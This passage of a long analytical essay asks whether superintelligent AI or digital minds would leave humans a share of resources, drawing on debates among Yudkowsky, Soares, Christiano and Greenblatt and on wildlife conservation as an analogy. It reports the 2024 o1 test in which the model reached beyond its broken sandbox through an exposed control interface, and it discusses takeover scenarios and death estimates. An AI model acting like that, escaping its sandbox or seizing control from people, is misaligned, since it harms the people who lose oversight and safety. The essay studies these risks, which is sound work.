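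Copying is a much bigger problem. If ten billion emulations at 20 watts each doubled in number every year, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 51 years. If each ran a thousand times faster, they would need it in about 41 years, only ten years sooner, because a thousandfold speedup raises power use about as much as ten doublings of the population.

Hanson argues in Extropy that copying would also remove the obstacles that hold back selection in ordinary families. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who would let investors copy her as long as the copy's life would be worth living. If even a few lawyers thought this way, they would keep agreeing to be copied until wages fell to the lowest level any of them would tolerate. Many of the others would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of one person.

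In Collins and Page's model, children inherit only part of their parents' tendency to have large families, and a generation takes 30 years. A copied mind starts with all of the original's values, and a generation takes only as long as building the hardware. A community of minds willing to copy themselves would also lose few members to the outside culture, at least at first.

Hanson does see one limit on copying, which is that emulations who copied themselves just because they liked company would become numerous for a time but then lose out to those who made copies only when the investment paid off. This limit works if each copy has to earn a living. Guaranteeing every copy an income, which seems the most generous rule, would remove the limit and reward copying the most.

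He would rather see governments tax copies than ban them, because a ban in one country would move the copying elsewhere or drive it underground. The money would go to people whose wages had collapsed, but he admits that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, also gives reasons to doubt that limits would hold: duplication would be cheap, and some digital minds could have a strong drive to replicate. Digital minds could become numerous enough to do more harm than humanity could, and preventing that would probably take stronger coordination than is likely to arrive in time.

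### Which of them would have a claim

A promise to support humanity has to specify whom it covers. A person with a longer life or a better memory is still one person and plainly keeps her claim to support. An emulation that replaces the person it was copied from is a harder case, but Shulman and Bostrom's principles would include it. Under those principles, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on a computer or came into existence differently. Someone who thinks emulations have no experiences could accept the principles and still deny that an emulation has a claim.

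The same principles make it hard to exclude copies. If an emulation of Anna counts as much as Anna did, then so does a second emulation that has lived its own life for thirty years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. A state could divide incomes the same way, which would keep the total fixed however many copies Anna made. This would seem fair on the day she made them, since each would remember agreeing to it. It would seem less fair to a copy that had since become a different person with its own needs.

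Theft would make this rule much worse. Hanson warns that an emulation who loses a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. If those copies were freed, a shared income would mean that they and the victim all had to live on one person's allowance. A state could make an exception for copies created without consent, but then people would have a reason to arrange the theft of their own copies.

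Stored backups are less of a problem than running copies. A backup that isn't running needs almost no energy, and it could make someone nearly immortal without adding another person to support. A state could promise to support one running version of each person and require anyone who starts another to fund it first. This requirement works like the parental bond, and it would be easier to defend if it applied equally to babies and copies.

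### Wants that stop growing and wants that don't

If humans received 0.01 percent of the Sun's output, in line with the split that Shulman and Bostrom propose, each of 10 billion people would have 3.8 trillion watts, about a fifth of all the power the world uses now. Somebody who wants health, friends, a beautiful home and time to enjoy them would need only a tiny fraction of that. Because wants like these stop at some level, a larger share of the Sun's output would not satisfy them any better.

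Other people may value each doubling of their resources equally. Starting from today's average of 1,700 watts, a ten-billionth of the Sun's output is about 44 doublings, and a ten-billionth of 0.01 percent of that output is about 31, so the small share is worth 70 percent of the large one. With a hundred billion Suns, it would be worth 84 percent. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 percent or more is therefore somewhat too high for people like this.

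For someone whose wants grow in proportion to the available resources, such as a person who wants as many descendants or copies as possible, 0.01 percent of the resources is only 0.01 percent as good as all of them. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise works for humanity only if most people don't want unlimited descendants or copies, or if the few who do can't multiply until they become the majority.

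Demand could stay small relative to the Sun's output even if people wanted far more experience for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think speedups might reach the millions, though costs would rise near the limits of the technology. If energy use rose only in proportion to speed, ten billion people running a million times faster would use 200,000 terawatts. That is slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but only one part in 1.9 billion of the Sun's output. Physics limits how fast one mind can run but does not similarly limit how many minds somebody might want to create.

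Whoever provides the resources could avoid an open-ended commitment by promising a fixed amount. People would then have to limit their numbers or become poorer, and a larger promise would only delay that choice. If they received the whole Sun instead of 0.01 percent of it, they would have 10,000 times as much, but the extra would last only 926 years if human demand grew by 1 percent a year, and 13 years if emulations doubled every year.

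## Whether AI systems would pay a cost because it is small

When AI systems control the resources, no shareholder or voter can secure support for people, so everything depends on what the systems themselves want.

### What the Arnault comparison refutes

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and who argue that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replies that Bernard Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion, although $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, and it would care that the gap faced Earth only if it valued something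 there.

Yudkowsky stresses that this point is narrow. Arnault may well give money to good causes, and he could easily buy a $77 cookie, but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Giving at random wouldn't help much either. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before his money ran out, but there are many more than 2.2 billion things to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

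If Anyone Builds It gives the everyday example of keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house. This would take almost no effort, yet you almost certainly don't do it, because you don't want to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would leave humans the 800 gigawatts their bodies run on only if it preferred the result to anything else it could do with that power.

These examples show that AI systems wouldn't necessarily pay a cost just because it is small. They don't show that an AI would have no wish to keep people alive, which Yudkowsky argues separately.

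### Whether an AI might want very little

People could also keep their sunlight if AI systems wanted little and stopped at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would be satisfied with such systems. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems, which takes persistence.

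His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

This is good evidence that training can make a system persist at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that the system would want unlimited energy for its own purposes, because a persistent worker may still stop when the task is done. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hardworking AI to serve it. If there are many AI systems, modest wants protect people only if every system has them or the modest systems can restrain the rest.

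### Why gains from trade do not guarantee support

Perhaps people could earn their sunlight by working for the AI systems. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo formalized in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at every task but still has the apprentice wind the bobbins, because doing it himself would take time away from the loom.

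Yudkowsky works through the arithmetic with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so both gain if they trade at two buns per hot dog. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

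Now suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land, and that the extra land would save it three hours, compared with the one hour it saves through trade. Freedonia would then gain more from conquest. Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if both countries go on existing and keep what they own. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Europeans who reached the Americas, for whom the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more than the inhabitants' land.

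The same problem arises with energy. Suppose a machine can do a person's job on 20 watts. An AI that only wanted the work done would pay the person no more than those 20 watts are worth. The person needs 100 watts of food and another 485 watts for a decent life. The person still has a comparative advantage at some job, but the wage won't buy enough to eat. If the AI already controls all 585 watts, it can get about 29 times as much work as the person would do by using them to run machines.

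In Ricardo's model, a country that dislikes the terms of trade can refuse them and make everything itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had that option. A later review of that post adds that nobody has to pay people whose resources they can take. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* accepts that an AI would trade with people who already had protective guarantees, but finds that trade itself adds no protection.

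The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, he agrees that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat. He still expects people to do well, partly because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialize. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that many readers objected that the number of horses collapsed even though horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines. He also expects humans to own the AI systems and spend the proceeds on things that other humans make. That may be a good reason for optimism, but it doesn't apply if the AI systems own everything.

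A sufficiently capable AI could also make its own trading partners. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

### How weak a preference could be enough

Christiano agrees that an AI would need a motive to spare humans, but argues that a very weak one would be enough. He estimates that an AI would gain so little by killing everyone that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to it than the resources. In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he called this the crux and complained that Soares had not addressed it. Soares answered that his post dealt only with a completely indifferent AI.

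Christiano thinks most human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of goals. His examples are protecting the environment, not killing people they mostly don't care about, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So a mind could be mostly selfish or strange and still have a minor concern that is enough to keep people alive.

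In a longer exchange with Soares the same year, Christiano focused on one such concern, kindness, by which he meant caring at least slightly about what existing weak beings want for themselves, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He thought humans collectively would give much more than a millionth of their resources to this. An AI that gave less than a trillionth would therefore be at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 percent confident that AI would be that unkind, and he saw no good basis for such confidence.

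Humans are only one example, and they may overestimate how common kindness is because they happen to have it. Christiano accepts that it would be a mistake to conclude that AI will like art just because humans do. But he thinks kindness is different, because any species that builds powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind to it, so humans aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to be kind. This deals with the bias, but the evidence still comes from a single example.

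As Christiano summarizes it, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from about ten accidents of our history. For example, people needed to trade favors, lived close to their allies, and used empathy to predict one another. On this view, aliens might have a 5 percent chance of ending up kind by a similar route, and AI systems almost none. Christiano concludes instead that if human kindness has that many separate sources, other minds may well have sources of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating humans, and their training rewards them for being kind.

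One weakness of the training argument is that training also rewards systems that only appear kind. Christiano found another objection more compelling. Evolution made people kind before they were very intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so enough training would remove kindness if it made the AI worse at its training tasks. He doubts that this will matter unless kindness really is a disadvantage in those tasks.

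### A share of wealth or a fixed price

Christiano measures an AI's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would give up. A commenter replying to Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called it a fallacy to expect slight caring to work this way. The commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper would just buy peaches rather than spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that cares slightly about humans might likewise choose another galaxy over Earth every time.

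Greenblatt meant caring enough to give up a tiny fraction of resources however rich the AI became. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this kind of caring described humans well but was a poor fit for generic systems trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method used to build many AI systems. Another commenter thought it implausible that a very advanced mind would ignore how much it could do with a billionth of its resources.

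A reader of the Redwood Research notes gives the example of an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose as much by killing 8 billion people as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to spare them. But if sparing them meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill them, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of everything it could reach. The AI in this example also gains only 10 units from a star that humans use, so it would give the survivors no more than it had to.

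Greenblatt admits that an AI might also never get around to it. People and organizations are bad at pursuing tiny goals that take few resources and are unrelated to whatever else they are doing. He thinks AI systems in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Pseudokindness and distorted wishes

Christiano used "kindness" to mean an AI's readiness to spend a small part of its resources on what weaker beings want. Soares calls this *pseudokindness*, because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. He accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, there would be a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future. But he thinks most ways of being pseudokind would turn out badly.

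An AI might grant every wish that takes less than a fixed amount of energy, and perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, but Soares asks whether it would then let the baby grow up. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. It also describes an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many ways an AI's care for humans could go wrong, and don't predict any of them.

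The AI's other preferences could also keep it from spending even a little on humans as they are. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI could likewise decide that the resources it set aside for humans would be better spent on an edited version of humanity, or on a replacement. One participant in the exchange expected an AI to be kind to some idealized humanlike mind, perhaps one optimized for producing internet text, and not to existing people. Being interesting would not protect people from being changed or replaced. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the book's website, argues that it would be horrible for an AI to value humans as historical relics.

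Christiano replied that this makes helping someone sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they try something else. They also respect its independence, and they don't need a full theory of what it would want on ideal reflection to know that it doesn't want to be killed. Another participant added that anyone afraid of mishandling an alien's wishes could leave the alien alone.

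Soares answered that people might never object. They could agree to each change in turn and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers, who might permanently commit themselves to foolish philosophies if they had the power. Christiano said he was asking only whether the outcome would be as bad as death.

Christiano has the better case about survival. Not killing people is a simple requirement that many forms of concern would include, and a slightly kind AI could meet it by doing very little. But the original argument is that people will flourish, and Soares's worry is more serious there, because an AI could keep people alive, honor most of their requests and still gradually turn them into something they would never have chosen.

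The exchange led Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI without human values would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly raised the chance of this to at least 1 in 1,000. They still disagreed about how closely an AI's natural concern would resemble human concern. Christiano thought an AI kind enough to give up only a trillionth might just store people's minds, but at a billionth he didn't think anyone would have to die.

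### What today's models can show

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2025 that many people find today's AI models considerate, but they think this reveals "fairly little" about how a more intelligent system with far more options would behave. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a model that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice, because it might act nicely for many reasons.

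If testers ran 10,000 independent trials and saw no harm to anyone, they could be 95 percent confident that the model would cause harm in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 trials of the same kind. But no trial can give the model real control over Earth's resources, which is the situation that matters most here. The result does little to show whether the model cares about people or has only learned that people approve of considerate answers, because either kind of model would pass.

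Bad behavior is hard to interpret too. When current models defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a confused or openly malicious persona rather than to be following a calculated plan. If a model's concern for people disappears whenever its persona changes, that concern isn't stable, but the lapse doesn't show that the model is indifferent the rest of the time. Considerate behavior today makes it somewhat more likely that AI can care about people, since we would expect such behavior if Christiano were right about the effects of training. It can't show whether the concern would survive much more training, or how much an AI would sacrifice for people.

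### Bargaining with distant beings

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Or it might suspect that it was in a simulation run by a more advanced civilization to see how it treated its creators.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a way to make the second possibility credible. If humanity builds superintelligent AI that shares its goals, it should later simulate many civilizations that fail to do so. The simulators would give ten real planets to each simulated AI that takes over but rewrites its own code so that it will never harm its humans. The AI must do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

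An AI that took over in the real world would then face a gamble. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if its world were real and gain ten if it were in one of these simulations. If *p* is the chance that it is in a simulation, and it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare people when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

In 2022, Soares argued against earlier versions of this idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He argues that somebody has to pay for humans to be spared, and that anyone rich enough to do so could buy many other things. He asks why simulators would reward an AI for sparing humans rather than for building giant gold obelisks. He also thinks an AI could recognize the real world, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation.

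Matolcsi answers that this is why the AI has to commit itself early, and that humanity's descendants would have better reasons than most to simulate this period of history. He says he would spend his own resources on such simulations. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares also objects that versions of humanity that succeed may be too rare to have enough resources to save those that fail. They also might not know what a failed version's AI wanted, or might prefer to keep their planets for themselves.

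The more modest version of the idea requires only aliens who would buy people from an AI. Soares concedes that an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted them, and that kind aliens might give those people somewhere to live. But the people would first have died, in the usual sense of the word, and would then depend on the aliens' compassion.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks an AI might prefer to sell stored minds because they would appeal to more buyers, including curious zookeepers. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered about as bad as death. There is no evidence for either view, because nobody has observed such a buyer.

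### How the estimates have changed

All of these numbers are personal judgments about what would happen if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions. Christiano's and Greenblatt's first estimates date from 2023.

| Source of estimate | Chance or expected number of deaths |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50 percent chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50 percent chance that more than 99 percent of people die, and about 33 percent that everyone does |
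| Greenblatt, later revision | 40 percent chance that more than half of people die, and 20 percent that more than 99 percent do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | About half of people die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction |

Soares was more pessimistic in 2023. His main guess was that people would end up dead, though he was not sure he would put the chance above 90 percent. Christiano's 50 percent estimate includes deaths from other causes, and he thought an AI was less likely to kill people out of indifference than during a conflict between AI systems.

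In the Redwood Research notes that break down his 2025 estimate, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. Together these give a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive would exist and be enough. That figure covers only deaths from industrial expansion. He counted deaths during the takeover separately.

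He became somewhat less optimistic in the comments on the Redwood Research notes, where he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people from about 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent. He also gave a 35 percent chance that AI systems would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade with other beings would give them an incentive to spend that much, provided that the AI systems cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else.

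If those two chances were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 percent. That is close to Greenblatt's original 85 percent, although he says the two are correlated. Someone who agreed with him about kindness but dismissed the idea of bargaining with distant beings would put the chance at only 35 percent, leaving about a 65 percent chance that AI systems have no sufficient motive.

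One reader of the notes put the chance of any motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gave about 1 percent to preferences from training, another 1 percent to trade with versions of humanity that had succeeded, and most of the rest to dealings with aliens.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, so his figures include some of the distorted outcomes Soares fears. But someone who lived out a long life in a sealed shelter after the oceans had boiled would count as a survivor.

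## What human conservation of wildlife shows

People control most of the land and water that other animals need, and they reserve some of it for animals that do no work for them. Wildlife conservation is the closest real case of a dominant species supporting weaker ones. Protecting the environment is also one of Christiano's examples of what a weak preference can achieve. Conservation has been measured, whereas forecasts about superintelligent AI lack such data.

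### How much people set aside

In August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45 percent of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03 percent of its seas, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, a database of records submitted by governments, landowners and communities. *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) gave 17.6 and 8.4 percent about two years earlier. The international target is 30 percent of each by 2030, but at the recent pace, land coverage would not reach 30 percent until around 2050. Farms and pastures take up about a third of the world's land, so people have reserved more than half as much land as they farm, although some land counts as both.

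The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, estimates that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019 on activities that benefit nature. Reversing the decline in biodiversity by 2030 would take $722 billion to $967 billion a year. Governments' domestic budgets provided 57 percent of the 2019 spending and philanthropy provided 4 percent, according to Altiorem's *Financing nature*, which summarizes the same research.

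Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* (2026) reports a newer United Nations estimate that $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023. These projects use ecosystems to solve human problems, for example mangroves to shield a coast from storms, so the total includes more than conservation. The table compares these sums with world output at market exchange rates, which was about $88 trillion in 2019 and $106 trillion in 2023.

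| Yearly amount | Dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for nature, 2019 | 5–6 billion | 0.006 percent |
| All spending that benefits nature, 2019 | 124–143 billion | 0.14–0.16 percent |
| Nature-based solutions, 2023 | 220 billion | 0.2 percent |
| Estimated need | 722–967 billion | 0.7–1.0 percent |
| Finance that harms nature, 2023 | 7.3 trillion | 7 percent |

Philanthropists alone give roughly $5 billion a year to nature conservation, 50 million times the $100 a year that Christiano counts as a trillionth of humanity's resources. Some conservation money buys things people need, such as clean water from a protected forest, but people also pay to keep species from which they expect little income, such as the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot with its own recovery program.

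Protection has also grown as the world has become richer. Estimated spending on conservation nearly tripled between 2012 and 2019, while the world economy grew by about a fifth. Greater wealth can't explain most of that rise, so either people became more willing to pay or researchers counted more kinds of spending.

Even so, in 2019 the world paid only between an eighth and a fifth of the estimated need. OECD's *Mobilising public and private finance for biodiversity* gives the agreed international goal as at least $200 billion a year, less than a third of that need. Estimates of the remaining gap range from $700 billion a year in BIOFIN's *Biodiversity Finance Trends 2025* to the $942 billion that Quartz reports.

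HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments, describes a report that found a $4 billion annual gap in international funding for protecting the planet's land and ocean. This is one of the smallest funding gaps, at less than one part in 25,000 of world output, but it is the biggest problem for the optimistic argument. Governments have agreed to the target and could easily afford the money, but they haven't provided it.

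Conservation is also a harder test than sparing Earth from a Dyson swarm would be, because it needs up to 1 percent of world output rather than a few parts in ten billion. That share is closer to the 1 or 2 percent of energy that goes to humans in the earlier period, when an AI economy is still confined to Earth. Shares of energy and money aren't strictly comparable, but people have so far declined to pay even the smaller share that conservation needs.

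Domestic government spending makes up about $190 billion of the $220 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Every US dollar invested in protecting nature is matched by $30 spent on destroying it* (2026). Governments can make indifferent taxpayers contribute. If only some AI systems cared about people, they might not be able to make the others contribute.

### What has happened to the animals

In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Today humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute. The study puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, according to Caltech's *Human dominance soars while wild biomass and movement decline*. Wild mammals' share of the total has therefore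 fallen from about half to 5 percent. An earlier estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, described in EcoWatch's *Humans and Big Ag Livestock Now Account for 96 Percent of Mammal Biomass*, put their share at 4 percent.

Much of this fall in share would have happened even if no wild mammals had been lost. If all 200 million tonnes of them were still alive, growth in the number of people and livestock would still have cut their share to 15 percent. The shrinking share is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself, and the 70 percent fall in their total weight is a better one.

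Nearly all known vertebrate species have survived these losses, even though people have taken most of the space the animals lived in. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild over the past 520 years. That is about 1 percent of the vertebrate species scientists have described, though some extinctions surely went unrecorded.

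Many of the surviving species are at risk of extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main global record of that risk. In December 2026 it covered 180,090 species and listed 50,633 of them (28 percent) as threatened, according to *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* (Nitnaware, 2026). IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) gives the same percentage, so the number of threatened species has grown mostly because more species have been assessed. Trends in individual species are more informative than this total. More than half of bird species are declining, and a study described by the University of Cambridge found six times more species declining than improving.

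Some recoveries are impressive. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that sei whales have increased from around 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to around 45,000. The whales may still be 50 to 70 percent below their 1956 level. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, disappeared from the wild in the 1970s, but captive breeding has restored a wild population of more than 1,200 mature animals.

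The whales recovered after most countries stopped hunting them, which meant giving up one industry. It is much harder to spare animals from the side effects of everything else people do. Food shortages have halved the Antarctic fur seal population since 2000, and scientists expect the loss of sea ice to halve the number of emperor penguins by the 2080s, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). People aren't harming the penguins on purpose, and a reserve wouldn't stop the ice from melting. Humans could be in a similar position if AI systems wished them well but kept heating the planet.

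### Protection that comes late or exists on paper

People did most of the damage to nature before they began protecting much of it. *Circling the drain* reports that people have altered 70 percent of the land where plants could grow and that the total mass of vegetation has halved since farming began about 11,000 years ago. According to Our World in Data, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85 percent over the past 100,000 years. About a quarter of the weight of wild land mammals was already gone by 10,000 years ago, before farming had spread far.

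The exact size of these early losses is uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that the researchers who produced widely quoted figures for prehistoric mammals warned that such numbers are very hard to estimate. Whaling is a better-documented example. The total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by some 70 percent since 1850, but the International Whaling Commission did not introduce its moratorium until 1986, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals*.

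An AI economy might follow the same order, expanding first and becoming generous once it was rich. That would be much worse for humans than it has been for the oryx. A few captive animals can rebuild a species, and conservationists can reasonably call that a success, but new people don't make up for those who died during the expansion. AI systems would at least know in advance what fast growth does to a habitat, while the first farmers had no idea they were starting a global decline.

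Even after protection begins, it may be weak. Protected Planet totals the area that governments and others report as protected, so its figures can include reserves with too few rangers. *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (Jones, Venter and colleagues, 2018) bases its finding on maps of roads, farms, towns and other signs of human activity inside protected areas.

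Reserves can still make a difference. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium and large mammals at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that probably lived there in the past. The mammals' average combined weight per site has fallen from 390 kilograms to 90. The sites that have kept the most are in protected areas. Protection may have saved those animals, or governments may have chosen to protect places where more animals were left.

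### Where reserves go and whom they serve

Governments tend to protect land that few people want. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) compared the locations of protected and unprotected land in 147 countries. In most countries, the protected land tended to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. Farmers and builders would probably have left such land alone anyway, so the total area protected overstates how much people have given up.

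If AI systems behaved the same way, whether they protected Earth would depend on how else they could use it. While Earth had the only factories, mines and power stations, it would be their most valuable place and the one they were least likely to protect. Once most industry had moved into space, they would give up less by protecting Earth, much as humans give up little by protecting a remote mountain. The danger for humans would therefore be greatest early on, even if the AI systems' preferences never changed.

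Protection can also be poor because many countries must agree to it, not only because an area has valuable alternative uses. A government can create a reserve in its own waters, but reserves on the high seas, which lie outside any country's waters, require international agreement. The high seas make up over 60 percent of the ocean's surface, but only 1.66 percent of them is protected, according to IUCN. About 10 percent of the whole ocean is protected, so the figure for national waters must be above 20 percent. The first treaty devoted to protecting marine life on the high seas came into force only in January 2026.

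People also run reserves according to their own wishes. The Government of Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026) describes conserved areas as places managed for the long-term good of biodiversity, which also give people opportunities to connect with nature. Neither purpose guarantees that any particular animal has a good life. The fanshell, an American freshwater mussel, has lost 90 percent of its historical range in the United States, partly because invasive zebra mussels attach to native mussels' shells. A manager who wants to save the fanshell has a reason to kill zebra mussels, even though they are animals too.

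In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares connects conservation with his worry that an AI would keep only an edited version of humanity. He thinks people who decided to preserve nature might also make deep changes to it, perhaps to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit human taste. Conservation today only partly supports this worry, because many conservationists value wildness and try to interfere as little as possible. But they can't redesign an ecosystem, so nobody knows how many would hold back if they could.

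### Horses after the car

The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, or one for every four people. After cars, trucks and tractors took over their work, the number fell nearly 90 percent, to about 3 million by 1960. It has since recovered to between 6 and 7 million horses, or about one for every 50 people.

Most of those horses are there for riding, sport and company. Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful are there because some people like having them around. The recovery since 1960 is mildly encouraging, since Americans kept more horses as they became richer, even though they no longer needed them. But owners choose which horses to breed and favor those that are pleasant to ride, so a horse's own preferences have little influence on whether it has foals.

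Owners sent many horses to slaughter, but they could have reached a similar decline over four decades mainly by breeding fewer, because few horses live past 30. AI systems that controlled housing, food and medicine could likewise let the human population shrink without harming anyone alive. Whether that would count as failing to support humanity depends on whether people had wanted more children.

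Soares doubts that cows are a more hopeful case just because people keep so many of them. He argues that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and he expects their numbers might collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. Domesticated animals now outweigh wild mammals about ten to one, so people have preserved far more animals for their usefulness than out of affection, but this has not given the animals good lives. A pig can have food, shelter and medicine and still live badly in a crowded shed, so the resources people devote to pigs are a poor measure of how well pigs live.

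### How much people like wild animals

Robin Hanson doubts that people like wild animals much, even though they speak well of them. In an argument about what kind of robots people should want, he says we value animals, children and immigrants largely as peaceful and productive partners, whereas wild animals don't obey laws and are hard to work with. He concludes that people should care more about sharing a workable system of law with robots than about the robots' exact values.

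A commenter was puzzled by the remark about animals and wrote that each generation of Americans has supported stronger protection for wild animals since Theodore Roosevelt refused to shoot a bear. The commenter also acknowledged that people compete less with wild animals than they used to and that wild animals have become rare.

The spending figures fit both views. People give wildlife far more than they would if they didn't care, but they put about 33 times as much money into activities that harm nature as into nature-based solutions. They also donate much more readily to protect bears or whales than freshwater snails, although Nitnaware reports that 44 percent of freshwater mollusc species are at risk of extinction. If AI systems' concern for others were as selective as ours, human welfare could depend on whether humans were among the species they favored.

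The commenter's point about rarity is more reassuring. People became more eager to protect bears once bears threatened few people. AI systems with nothing to fear from people might likewise find them easier to tolerate, if people survived the period when they still posed a threat to AI.

### Where the analogy breaks down

No animal had any say in what humans would value, but humans build AI systems and can try to make them care about people. This is the most important difference in our favor, but it helps only if we succeed, and Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

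People can also explain what they want. Conservationists have to infer a whale's needs from where it feeds and breeds, while a person can reject a proposed home or ask for a different doctor. Animals have never been able to hold humans to an agreement, but people can write contracts, own property and organize, so they might secure support before they lose power.

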